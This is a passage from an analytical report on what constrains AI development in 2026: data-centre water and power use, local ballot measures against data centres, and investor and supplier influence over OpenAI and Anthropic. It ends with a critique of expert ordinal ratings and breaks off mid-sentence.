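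A data center can evaporate water even if it has the "closed-loop" cooling that companies often advertise. The closed loop circulates the same liquid past the chips for years, but the heat still has to leave the building, and if a cooling tower removes it, the tower evaporates water.

Van de Graaf writes that power plants account for most of AI's water use. A typical nuclear or coal plant turns about a third of its heat into electricity, so it must shed about two kilowatt-hours of heat for each kilowatt-hour of electricity it produces. Removing all that heat by evaporating water would take 3 litres per kilowatt-hour of electricity, twice as much as the data centre's own cooling. Real plants use somewhat less, and wind turbines and solar panels use almost none.

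Colossus 2 avoids most of this. Epoch AI found that it uses dry cooling, and simple gas turbines release their waste heat through the exhaust. In effect, the company reduced its need for water by burning more gas, which increased air pollution for the neighbours.

Chip factories use water mainly to rinse wafers, and a large one can take in tens of millions of litres a day. During Taiwan's 2021 drought, the government stopped irrigating large areas of farmland while the chip factories kept running, partly on water TSMC brought in by lorry.

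### Water disputes in Santiago and Memphis

In 2020, the authorities approved a Google data centre in Cerrillos, part of Santiago in Chile, that would have drawn water from the local aquifer. Residents objected during a long drought, and in February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the approval because the review had not properly considered how climate change would affect the aquifer. That September, Google announced that it would restart the application process with a design that used air cooling.

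The residents won an important change to the design, and the project was delayed by years. But because Google could replace the water with electricity, the dispute was more about how to build the data centre than what it could be used for.

Memphis got less from SpaceXAI. Pallone recounts that in 2024, when construction of the first Colossus began, the company committed to building an $80 million wastewater recycling plant to spare the city's drinking-water aquifer. Local officials described the company as "verbally on the hook". In April 2026 it paused work on the plant to finish Colossus 2, and in June the city's mayor said work might not resume until March 2027. By then the company had its buildings and much of its power, so the city had little left to withhold.

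Companies still build data centres in dry places, despite disputes over water in Arizona, Spain and Singapore. By Van de Graaf's figures, two-thirds of new American data centres since 2022 are in water-stressed regions. Developers seem to choose sites mainly for their power and network connections and then adapt the cooling.

### What the November 2026 ballots can stop

On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 US states decided 41 local measures about data centres, according to a CNBC count quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). The industry lost all but one of them. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility bills and pollution.

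The measures covered in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) varied a lot. Ohio had 21 of them. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio towns banned data centres outright, while four more banned those using over 25 megawatts, which is less than 3% of the power load of Colossus 2's computing equipment. Some of the Illinois votes were only advisory. A Wisconsin community will now vote on any development costing more than $450 million. If chips count towards that total, an AI site with about 12 megawatts of computing equipment would reach the threshold. The industry's only success was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews of industrial projects.

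A binding ban can keep a data centre out of a town, but it doesn't apply in the next town and generally can't close sites that are already running, of which Ohio has more than 200. State legislatures can often override local rules. The results are also weak evidence of how other places would vote, because opponents had organised in the towns where the question reached the ballot.

State action would be harder to avoid. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on new data centres. Ruddock (2026) reports in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that Gina Hinojosa, who won the election for governor of Texas, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions. The state's new senator, James Talarico, wants to end a data-centre sales-tax exemption that is projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion. A moratorium in Texas would close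 off a very large market, and neighbouring states might copy it.

### Why a local veto rarely becomes influence over AI

A single site needs many approvals, but a company can try many sites. Suppose that a project needs four approvals and has a 70% chance of getting each. If the decisions are independent, any one site succeeds with a probability of 0.7⁴, or 24%. A company that tries ten sites has a chance of

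1 − (1 − 0.24)¹⁰ ≈ 94%

of getting at least one. Each gatekeeper can easily stop a site, but it is very unlikely to stop the company.

The decisions aren't really independent, because higher electricity bills can turn voters against data centres all over the country at once. If the chance of each approval fell to 40%, ten sites would give the company only a 23% chance. Local opposition could therefore become a national limit without anyone coordinating it, which would slow AI down but still leave developers with nobody to bargain with.

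SemiAnalysis estimates that an AI cloud can earn $10 billion to $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so opening a 400-megawatt site six months late would cost $2 billion to $2.4 billion in revenue. In principle, a town could ask for a great deal in return for preventing such a delay. Its position is weakest before construction, when the developer can still leave. It would be stronger once the developer had spent billions on the site, but by then the town has usually granted the developer's permits.

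The law limits what gatekeepers can do, even when they have a strong position. A utility can generally refuse a customer because its lines are full, but not because it dislikes the customer's research. An air regulator can require filters to limit pollution. These legal limits may matter more than the number of gatekeepers in determining whether scarcity gives them power over AI, since a single national utility with the same duties would have no more say over AI than many local ones.

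Ireland and Singapore are useful tests of central control because each is small enough for one public body to control access nationally. Singapore stopped approving data centres in 2019 and now allows them only under strict efficiency rules. In 2022 Ireland's grid operator froze new projects except those that could generate their own electricity. Both got developers to accept conditions, which shows that central control gives a government more than the power to delay. But the conditions concerned energy, and developers that didn't like them could go to another country.

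### Firms and countries that can supply themselves

When the grid is full, companies with money can build their own power plants, while others have to wait. SpaceXAI accounts for 67% of the order book at Solaris, which rents it most of its turbines. In May 2026 Musk also bought APR Energy, which owns more than a gigawatt of mobile turbines and says it can start them in as little as 30 days (Latitude Media's *What to know about Elon Musk’s billion dollar turbine deal*). A smaller developer looking for temporary power next year will have fewer machines to choose from, and a rival may own some of them. Local refusals can therefore unintentionally concentrate AI development.

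China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its government can push transmission lines through faster than American states can agree on them. Gulf governments control the fuel, land and utilities. Abu Dhabi plans a 5-gigawatt campus, about five times the present size of Colossus 2.

A country with spare electricity still needs chips. China has plenty of power but a shortage of accelerators. Its power does help it use Huawei's chips, which need more electricity for the same work. The Gulf states depend on American licences for advanced chips, but they can offer electricity in return, which is particularly useful while American sites wait years for a grid connection. This advantage will grow if more American states restrict data centres.

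### Electricity permits as a form of AI oversight

Some people concerned with AI safety want governments to use electricity as an additional way to oversee AI. Software is easy to copy and move, but a site that needs hundreds of megawatts is large, slow to build and dependent on permits. Before connecting one, the authorities could require its owner to disclose who will use the chips and whether they will train leading models, and auditors could check the answers. A site that broke the rules might wait longer for extra power, and in an emergency the government could order it disconnected. Utilities would rely on a specialised agency's decisions rather than judge AI models themselves.

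Parts of this have precedents. Hydro-Québec, Quebec's public utility, has electricity rules that depend on what a customer's computers are doing. It puts cryptocurrency miners in their own customer class and can make them cut their demand to 5% of its recent peak at two hours' notice, for up to 300 hours a year. The European Union already requires data centres above 500 kilowatts to report their energy and water use every year.

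One objection is that developers could avoid the grid. Colossus 2 had no utility power, so a rule about grid connections would not have covered it. A rule about air permits would have covered it on paper, but the company ran dozens of turbines without permits. To be effective, the requirement would have to apply to large computing sites however they got their electricity.

Developers could also move to places without such rules, so a state that acted alone would mostly lose construction jobs to its neighbours. Using emergency powers to disconnect a data centre could disrupt hospitals and banks that depend on it, and batteries or generators may keep it running anyway. Officials could use lists of customers for surveillance, or approve power for their political allies first. And if dangerous AI systems eventually run on small amounts of hardware, large electricity bills will no longer reveal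 them.

Disclosure looks more practical than emergency disconnection. Colossus 2 was impossible to hide. Journalists filmed its turbines with a drone, and Epoch AI estimated its computing power partly from satellite images of its cooling equipment. But aerial and satellite images can't show which models a company is training or who is renting the chips. A legal duty to report that would add information outsiders can't get, with little burden on companies that comply.

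A national government would probably have to impose it. In the Southaven case, the US government instead tried to stop the NAACP from enforcing an existing law against an AI company. The obstacle at present is a lack of political will more than a lack of legal precedent.

### The seven conditions and the "distributed" rating

| Link | Electricity | Water |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Held | Weak, because dry cooling replaces most of it |
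| Slow supply | Held for grid lines and large turbines, weaker for mobile ones | Held in dry regions |
| Few holders | Failed in the United States, closer to holding in Ireland and Singapore | Mostly failed |
| Refusal | Held for a single site | Held for a single site |
| Unequal harm | Weak before construction, strong once a site depends on the supply | Weak if the developer can redesign |
| Concession | Energy efficiency and on-site generation | Air cooling in Santiago, an unbuilt recycling plant in Memphis |
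| Lasting power | Weak once a site has its own supply | Weak once a site stops needing much water |

An expert could reasonably rate control of electricity and water as "distributed". The rating fits water almost everywhere. It also fits American electric utilities and permits, but not large gas turbines, most of which come from three companies, or countries with one grid operator. The rating also doesn't show which developers can do without the gatekeepers. Two developers may face the same five-year queue, but one with $3 billion to spend on turbines can avoid the wait, while one without it can't.

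## Capital: what investors and lenders can demand

Investors have gained more say over AI developers than any electricity utility or memory maker has. Microsoft's agreements with OpenAI affected which models OpenAI could release and who could sell them. Investors get terms like these when few others are offering money. But by November 2026, so many people wanted to invest in Anthropic that it could sell them shares that gave them almost no control.

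### What each kind of money buys

Shareholders own part of a company and usually vote on its directors. A large investor may also negotiate a board seat or a veto over decisions such as a merger.

Lenders own no share of the company, but it has to repay them. Loan agreements usually contain covenants, which are conditions the borrower must keep meeting. Suppose a data-centre company owes its lender $1 billion a year and has promised to keep its income at or above 1.3 times that amount. If its income falls from $1.5 billion to $1.2 billion, it breaks the covenant even though it can still pay. The lender may then be able to refuse further loans, demand full repayment or take over the site. Lenders therefore have little say over a borrower until it gets into financial trouble.

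Some of the funding AI developers get also ties them to a supplier. A cloud company can invest credits for its own machines instead of cash, so the developer can't spend the investment elsewhere. In a purchase commitment, the developer promises to buy a certain amount of computing over several years. The supplier can borrow against that promise to build the data centre, but the developer has to pay even if it later finds a cheaper supplier.

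| Form | What the provider usually gets | When it matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | Votes, sometimes a board seat or a veto | When shareholders choose directors or approve a merger |
| Loans | Interest, covenants, a claim on assets | When the borrower runs short of cash |
| Cloud credits | A developer that builds on the investor's machines | While the developer can't afford another cloud |
| Purchase commitments | Payments for years ahead | When demand or prices fall |
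| Sovereign investment | Shares, sometimes alongside deals between governments | When the investing state wants chips or data centres |

### Microsoft and OpenAI up to November 2023

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019, when few companies had both the money and the computers that OpenAI needed. It put in $1 billion and became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. Its commitments later grew to $13 billion, of which it had paid $11.9 billion by June 2026, according to *OpenAI撑起微软七成AI收入，合作背后竞争升温* (陆, 2026). In return, Microsoft got a share of OpenAI's earnings and a licence to use its technology, but no vote on the board. A non-profit controlled OpenAI, and the directors' duty was to its mission, not to investors.

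On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and told Microsoft only shortly before announcing it. Microsoft then offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to accept unless the board resigned. Five days after his dismissal, Altman had a deal to return, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. Microsoft received a non-voting observer seat on the new board, which it gave up the following July.

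The board had the legal authority to choose OpenAI's leader, and Microsoft had none. Microsoft had influence because it could offer employees jobs and the computing power to continue their work instead of staying at OpenAI. The employees also had their own reasons to want Altman back, including a planned sale of their shares, so Microsoft's offer was not the only cause of his return. Semafor reported at the time that OpenAI had received only a fraction of Microsoft's latest $10 billion, much of it as computing instead of cash, so Microsoft could also withhold the rest.

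This is the clearest case of a supplier of money and computing power influencing who ran a leading AI developer. It prompted a British inquiry that December, according to TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft’s $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay*. The law firm Macfarlanes explains that British merger law recognises three levels of control: material influence, control in practice and legal control. The competition regulator, the CMA, decided in 2025 that Microsoft had not moved from material influence to control in practice. It dated that influence to 2019, long before the board crisis.

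### How OpenAI loosened the agreement

The original agreement seems to have restricted both companies in several ways, because OpenAI (2025) presented the following permissions as new when it announced renegotiated terms in October of that year. OpenAI could release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. It could also develop some products with other companies and serve American national-security customers from any cloud. Microsoft could pursue artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at most work, without OpenAI.

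One of the new terms restricted Microsoft. If it uses OpenAI's technology to build AGI before anyone has declared that AGI exists, its models are subject to thresholds on computing power, set well above the systems that trained leading models at the time. The companies probably agreed to these terms for commercial reasons, but the terms are binding conditions on how both develop AI, and they go further than anything China, TSMC or any utility is known to have obtained.

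OpenAI gained its new freedom partly by promising to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal, which had let it claim new computing contracts before OpenAI could give them to a competitor. Microsoft also ended up with a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth some $135 billion, or eleven times what it had paid in.

In February 2026 Amazon announced that it would invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Two months later, OpenAI (2026) announced that Microsoft's licence would no longer be exclusive and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud. OpenAI still has to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2030, up to a cap. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that the share is 20% and that the payments no longer depend on technical progress. The original agreement would have ended Microsoft's exclusivity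 if OpenAI reached AGI, so both companies had a large financial interest in how AGI was defined.

The timing suggests that Amazon's money helped OpenAI end its exclusive arrangement with Microsoft, though neither side has published its negotiations. Amazon finished paying by the end of July and holds about 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*. Amazon paid about $10 billion per percentage point, while Microsoft paid about $0.4 billion per point and also got years of exclusive rights. Microsoft took a much bigger risk but faced far less competition.

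Refusing OpenAI anything important would now be expensive for Microsoft. 陆 reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $24.1 billion in the year to June 2026, around 70% of its estimated AI revenue. In the next quarter the figure was $10 billion, about 11% of all Microsoft's revenue and more than it made from Xbox (Bishop 2026, *Bigger than Bing or Xbox*). Microsoft has reduced its dependence on OpenAI by investing in Anthropic and the French developer Mistral, and by releasing seven models of its own in June.

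### Anthropic's founders, trustees and shareholders

When Anthropic went public in November 2026, it had five classes of shares. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes them.

| Class | Main holders | Vote | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
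| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects most of the board | No |
| N | Amazon, Google and other business partners | None, unless the law requires one | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |

An investor who bought every Class A share in Anthropic would still lose every general vote to the founders' single Class F share. The general vote elects only three of the seven directors, and the trust chooses the other four. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes the filing's warning that Class A holders generally "will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote.

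The trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. In principle, its four directors could replace the chief executive. But Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Employees lose their voting shares if they join a rival. Anthropic's founders, trustees and staff therefore have the most formal power over it, and they don't hold that power in return for investment. OpenAI's employees had no formal vote in November 2023, but they too had more power than the company's investors. Skilled staff may be harder for a leading AI developer to replace than shareholders.

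Shareholders could gain some influence later. If the founders can't reach a majority on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. Even then, the trust would elect most of the board.

Investors accepted these terms readily. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, above the $70 to $78 it had first proposed, and expects to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a private sale to suppliers (Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*). Shares with weak voting rights are common in new listings. Lichtenberg cites data showing that 41% of American companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Trusts that elect most of the board are much less common.

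### The rights in the suppliers' contracts

Seven suppliers bought $26 billion of non-voting Anthropic shares in the private sale: Google, Nvidia, AMD, Broadcom, Micron, Microsoft and an investment arm of TSMC. Including its earlier investments, Google owns 13.4% of the company, and Amazon owns 14.6%. Neither stake carries a general vote, but the suppliers' contracts with Anthropic give them rights that their shares don't.

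Broadcom leases computing equipment to Anthropic and has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, a form of debt, in place of rent. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that the notes carry 9% interest in normal conditions and 13% if Anthropic issues them while in breach of the agreement. Interest compounds quarterly, so a note for $1 billion of rent would grow to about $1.56 billion after five years at 9%, or $1.90 billion at 13%. Anthropic can't take the loan in cash, so it can't use it to rent another company's chips.

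Other suppliers have attached conditions to their investments. Google can make up to $30 billion of its investment conditional on Anthropic meeting revenue targets. AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic's shares as Anthropic installs AMD chips, which gives Anthropic a reason to use them. These terms influence which machines Anthropic builds on and how fast it has to grow. Zinner cautions that no supplier is known to have used its rights to pressure Anthropic.

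Such rights would matter more if Anthropic ran short of money. It has about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to its filings, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. These include $417 billion of leases that have not yet begun (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*) and at least $110 billion for Amazon's cloud through April 2036 (EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026)).

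Anthropic can easily meet the early payments. About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months from October 2026. By Mowshowitz's count, the company had $131 billion on hand before going public, so with the money raised by going public it could pay that amount three and a half times over. But the full $895 billion equals more than 13 years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, so Anthropic will need much higher revenue, more investment or new terms from its suppliers. If it couldn't pay a creditor, the founders' 50.1% would not protect it.

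The cloud companies also control part of Anthropic's access to customers. EconoTimes reports that their online marketplaces brought in 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11% in 2023. Amazon, Google and Microsoft each own shares in Anthropic, rent it computing power, sell its models and compete with it, so each has more ways to hurt it than an ordinary shareholder would. But they also compete with one another, and all three clouds offer Anthropic's models, so Anthropic could move much of its business if one of them made unreasonable demands.

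### Chip makers that invest in their customers

Investments like these are often called circular, because some of the money returns to the investor as orders. Nvidia and Microsoft committed $15 billion to Anthropic alongside a deal that could lead Anthropic to buy about $30 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, according to AllMind. In April 2026 Amazon invested $5 billion and offered up to $20 billion more, while Anthropic promised to spend at least $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years. The memory makers Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron joined Anthropic's funding round in May (Roytburg, 2026).

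Investing in a customer costs a chip maker less when chips are plentiful. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on the chip maker's accelerators. At a gross margin of 75%, those accelerators cost $2.5 billion to make. In a glut they might otherwise have gone unsold, so the chip maker gives up only $2.5 billion for its shares. In a shortage another customer would have paid $10 billion for them, so the shares cost the full amount. Chip makers therefore have the strongest reason to finance their customers when demand is weak, and doing so makes demand look stronger than it is.

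Accelerators and memory are scarce in late 2026, so these deals are probably not hiding a lack of buyers, but they do spread risk. Amazon reported $53.4 billion of pre-tax non-operating income for the second quarter, mostly from the rising value of its Anthropic stake. If Anthropic's value fell sharply, some of its most important suppliers would lose money on their shares just as they began to worry about its orders.

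Circular investment also lets a supplier favour one developer without cutting its prices for everyone. A developer with no such investor has to pay for its chips in cash. But so far, the leading developers have avoided depending on any one backer. Anthropic took money from all three memory makers and from the rival chip designers Nvidia and AMD, so none of them can expect its loyalty.

### Gulf money, data centres and chips

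Some sovereign funds, which invest on behalf of a state, want only a financial return. Singapore's fund, GIC (2026), invested in Anthropic's May round and obtained no known privileges. The announcement mostly describes the computing capacity Anthropic had arranged, including up to 5 gigawatts from Amazon and another 5 from Google and Broadcom.

The Gulf governments have also wanted data centres and chips at home. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined OpenAI's 2024 funding round and in January 2025 became one of the first backers of Stargate, OpenAI's programme of American data centres. That May, the American and Emirati governments announced the 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, and OpenAI agreed to set up a 1-gigawatt site there. The United Arab Emirates promised in turn to finance American data centres at least as large and powerful as its own. In November 2025 the US government allowed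 G42, the Emirati company behind the campus, and Humain, its Saudi counterpart, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips.

The Gulf states' capital, electricity and good relations with the Trump administration helped them get these chips, but they still needed American licences. They got computing power and a role in where companies build data centres, but they are not known to have gained a say over any American developer's models.

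A large investor might influence a developer without any formal right to. In July 2025, Wired published a memo in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told employees that the company would seek Gulf investment. He thought Anthropic could limit the investors to a financial role, but he worried that the prospect of their money in future rounds would give them some soft power and make their requests harder to refuse. Qatar's sovereign fund invested in Anthropic that September. Outsiders would have trouble detecting such influence if Anthropic acted on an investor's wishes without being asked.

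### Whether money was running short in October 2026

In October 2026, *The AI boom's next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) reported growing fear and exasperation among the lenders who finance the boom. Before Anthropic's listing, Gil Luria of the investment firm D.A. Davidson argued that SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic would together need enough money to disrupt capital markets (Euronext). He thought the companies were racing to sell shares before the money ran out.

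Lack of money clearly did not limit Anthropic in the month it completed its offering, five weeks after Hoffman's report. Including the private sale, it raised nearly $120 billion before fees. Suppliers provided $26 billion of that, including $12.5 billion that Google and AMD had already promised to invest later. Other investors bought about $94 billion of shares, at a price above the proposed range.

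The result is consistent with real strain elsewhere. Lenders to data-centre builders receive fixed interest, so they don't share in the profits if AI succeeds, but they can lose heavily if a tenant stops paying. They care about the tenant's credit rating, a point that *Anthropic, Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) makes about the companies building for Anthropic. A builder with less well-known tenants may be unable to borrow even in a month when a leading developer raises $120 billion.

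Higher interest rates alone would not stop the best projects. At Colossus 2's cost per gigawatt, a 1-gigawatt site needs about $38 billion. If its owner borrowed all of that, an extra three percentage points of interest would cost about $1.1 billion a year, or roughly a tenth of the $10 billion to $12 billion that SemiAnalysis expects such a site to earn. The much greater danger, as with turbines, is that suppliers refuse, in this case that investors and lenders won't provide the money at any price.

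One lender's refusal hardly matters in normal times, because another lender's dollar is just as useful. The elasticity of substitution between lenders is therefore very high. If it were 20, the formula of Clayton and colleagues implies that losing half of all lenders would raise a borrower's costs by only about 4%. In a panic, though, lenders react to the same bad news and withdraw together, so the remaining lenders can't fill the gap. No single lender has bargaining power over the borrower when the panic starts, but anyone who still has cash soon does.

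### Who would gain from a crash

The largest companies are the most likely to have cash. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, warns that an AI bust like the railway busts could let dominant firms absorb their rivals unless regulators act first. After the panic of 1893, American railways with about a quarter of the country's track went bankrupt, and bankers combined many of them into a few large systems.

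AI developers could follow the same path. A company that spends $30 billion a year and earns $20 billion must raise the other $10 billion from outside. If investors stop funding it and it has $15 billion in the bank, it has 18 months to cut its costs, find new revenue or sell itself. Amazon, Google and Microsoft can pay for AI from their other businesses. Marciniak argues that the high fixed costs of AI already favour companies that can finance projects internally. Some of these companies are also creditors and shareholders of the smaller developers, so they would take part in any rescue and could ask for exclusive rights of the kind Microsoft once had.

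On the other hand, a crash could make it cheaper to compete with the large firms. Marciniak points to the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s, which left behind infrastructure that remained valuable after share prices fell. If the price of renting accelerators halved, a new developer could pay about $35 billion for the computing that costs Anthropic $70.7 billion under its existing commitments. Microsoft would also lose revenue if OpenAI cut its orders, and Amazon would have to write down its Anthropic shares.

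Cheap computing after a crash would help newcomers less than cheap fibre-optic cable did after 2000. Cable lasts for decades, but accelerators fall behind newer models within a few years, so newcomers would have to raise money to replace their accelerators soon after the crash, when investors were most cautious. Buildings and grid connections would keep their value longer, but the largest companies already own many of them. A crash would therefore probably help the largest firms at first, if regulators let them buy struggling developers. Its later effects are harder to predict because they depend on how much computing comes up for sale and who can still borrow to buy it.

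### How the chain held for OpenAI and Anthropic

| Link | Microsoft and OpenAI, 2019 to 2023 | Anthropic's investors in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Held | Held for future commitments, weak for the next year |
| Slow supply | Held, since few would fund so risky a company | Failed; it raised nearly $120 billion in one offering |
| Few holders | Nearly one | Failed |
| Refusal | Possible while much of the investment was still unpaid | Possible where money depends on revenue or installed chips |
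| Unequal harm | Held at first, weaker as Microsoft's products came to rely on OpenAI | Weak, since suppliers want its orders |
| Concession | Exclusive rights and apparent limits on releasing models | Non-voting shares, with conditions on hardware and growth |
| Lasting power | Much of it gone by April 2026, though the licence runs to 2032 | Depends on whether revenue grows as fast as the commitments |

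In November 2026 an expert could fairly rate capital as the least constrained input for a leading developer. That rating would have been wrong for OpenAI in 2019, and it may be wrong for many data-centre builders now. It could also go out of date faster than a rating of any other input, because investors can change their minds in a week, while a memory shortage lasts for years.

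## What expert scores can and cannot show

An expert can rate an AI input in minutes, without the trade data or elasticities that a model needs. The rating is usually a word, such as "tight" or "concentrated", in each of several columns. To find which input matters most, a reader has to combine the columns, and the resulting ranking can depend more on how the reader combines them than on what the expert knows.

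### A tie between memory and electricity

The table below shows how an expert in late 2026 might rate memory and electricity on four measures: how scarce the input is, how long new supply takes, how much AI needs it, and how concentrated control of it is. The numbers code each rating from 1 (least serious) to 4 (most serious).

| Input | Scarcity | Time | Need | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
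| Memory | Binding (4) | Medium (2) | High (3) | Concentrated (3) | 12 |
| Electricity | Tight (3) | Very long (4) | High (3) | Distributed (2) | 12 |

Electricity and memory tie when each column counts once. An analyst who worries most about delays might count the time column twice, which puts electricity ahead by 16 to 14. Another who worries most about control might count the control column twice, which puts memory ahead by 15 to 14. The analysts rank the inputs differently even though they agree about every fact in the table.

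Memory scores one point more than electricity on scarcity and on control, and two points less on time. It therefore comes out ahead whenever

weight on scarcity + weight on control > 2 × weight on time

Memory and electricity have the same rating in the need column, so that column doesn't affect which one leads. If someone picked each weight at random between 0 and 1, each input would lead half the time, so these ratings can't rank the two until someone decides how much each of the other columns matters.

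The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's research centre, points out that all weights, including equal ones, are essentially value judgements. It illustrates the effect of weights with an index of technological achievement for 23 countries. South Korea ranked fifth when all eight indicators counted equally. It ranked second when the weights were based on comparing the indicators in pairs, which raised the combined weight of high-tech exports and university education from 25% to 46%.

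### Why ordered categories don't add up

Ratings like these form an ordinal scale, which puts things in order without measuring the distance between them. "Binding" is worse than "tight", but nobody has established that the step between them equals the step from "long" to "very long". Any increasing numbers would represent a column's labels equally well. If "very long" counted as 5 instead of 4, electricity would rank first, and if "binding" counted as 5, memory would. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, calls such numbers mere placeholders for the labels. He observes that few people would try to multiply "high" by "moderate", but multiplying 3 by 2 seems reasonable.

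Categories also hide large differences within them. Suppose "binding" means a shortage of more than 20%, "tight" means 5% to 20%, and "long" means two to five years. An input that is 22% short for two and a half years scores 4 + 3, and one that is 19% short for almost five years scores 3 + 3. The first shortage removes 55% of a year's supply and the second removes about 93%, so the shortage with the lower score does much more damage.

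The same thing can happen with official scales. Krisper retells an example about two fuel leaks rated on an American military standard for frequency and severity. One machine leaks an ounce five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both arguably get the top rating for frequency, but an ounce counts as negligible in severity, so the first leak gets a medium score overall and the second a high one. Yet the first machine loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second.

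The example comes from the risk analyst Tony Cox's study of the mathematics of these tables, known as risk matrices. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The tables do worst when frequent hazards tend to be mild and severe ones rare, and can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Scarcity and concentration sometimes follow a similar pattern in AI's supply chain, with one high where the other is low, as with grid connections and gallium.

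Ordinal ratings can still settle some comparisons. If one input rates at least as high as another in every column, and higher in at least one, it ranks higher under any positive weights. An expert who called EUV machines "binding", "very long", "high" and "single point" would therefore rank them above both memory and electricity, whatever the weights. But in many comparisons of interest, such as memory against electricity, each input rates higher than the other in some column, so their order depends on the weights.

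### A high score can hide a missing condition

Adding the columns also lets a high rating in one make up for a low rating in another. The OECD handbook gives the example of two countries, one with scores of 21, 1, 1 and 1 and the other with four scores of 6. Both sets of scores add up to 24, although the countries would be very different places to live. Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root gives 2.1 for the first country and 6 for the second.

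Power over AI depends on seven conditions that must all hold, so an average greatly understates the effect of one weak condition. Suppose an input has a 90% chance of meeting each of six conditions but only a 5% chance of meeting the last. The average is 78%, but if the conditions are independent, the chance that all seven hold is under 3%. Under the same assumption, an input with a 78% chance of meeting each condition has the same average but a 17% chance of meeting all seven.

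Electricity's score of 12 shows the problem with adding the columns. The long wait for a grid connection gives it as many points as memory, but nobody could use the electricity shortage to influence AI developers, and a long wait doesn't make up for that. Adding the columns doesn't identify the current bottleneck either, because output depends on whichever input runs out first.

### Overlapping rows and linked shortages

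A table may list chip fabrication, memory and computing power in separate rows, but the accelerators that provide computing power contain both memory and fabricated chips. A memory shortage then appears in both the memory and computing rows. If a government treats every row as a separate problem, it will focus too much on hardware.

Indicators that overlap can still be worth scoring separately. The OECD handbook discusses two indicators of how ready businesses are for the internet, the share of firms that use it and the share that have a website. Their correlation in 2003 was 0.88, yet they could still measure different things. Similarly, memory and fabrication deserve separate rows because different companies control them. Computing power belongs in a separate table of results because memory and fabrication produce it.

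Rating each input alone causes another problem, because whether one input is scarce depends on the supply of the others. In the earlier example of accelerator production, memory became scarce only when packaging capacity tripled. An expert asked in 2024 whether memory was a bottleneck could have answered "no" for that year and "yes" for the year after packaging expanded. A single rating doesn't show which situation the expert had in mind.

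Shortages can also make one another worse, but adding scores assumes that each factor does the same harm regardless of the others. The handbook gives a counterexample from environmental science, in which the combined damage to plants from several acidifying pollutants was substantially greater than the sum of their separate effects. A developer short of both new chips and electricity may be in a similar position. It could keep its old chips running for longer if it had enough power, or do more work with the same power if it had enough new chips.

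### What the columns leave out

The four columns cover need, slow supply and few holders. They don't cover whether the holder can lawfully refuse, whether refusing would hurt the holder more than the target, or whether the holder wants anything besides money. These omissions matter a lot for utilities, whose legal duties limit what they can refuse, and for memory makers, which have mostly sought money.

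Extra columns would help, but they would be harder to fill in. A government's willingness to withhold supplies can change much faster than the time needed to build a factory. That willingness also depends on the target and the demand, so a single rating for China's willingness to withhold gallium would be of little use. An expert would have to rate it for a specific target, demand and date.

### Agreement between raters

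If a table omits the raters' names and individual scores, readers can't tell whether it reports a consensus or one person's opinion. This matters because well-qualified people can disagree about basic facts. Harford (2026) recalls in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed highly respected analysts disagreeing fundamentally about how the Cold War was going.

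Averaging can hide such disagreement. If half the experts rate an input's scarcity 1 and the other half rate it 4, the average is 2.5, a moderate rating that none of them gave.

Simple percentages of agreement can also mislead. Suppose two experts rate the scarcity of thirteen inputs and agree on nine, or 69%. A common measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement they would reach by chance:

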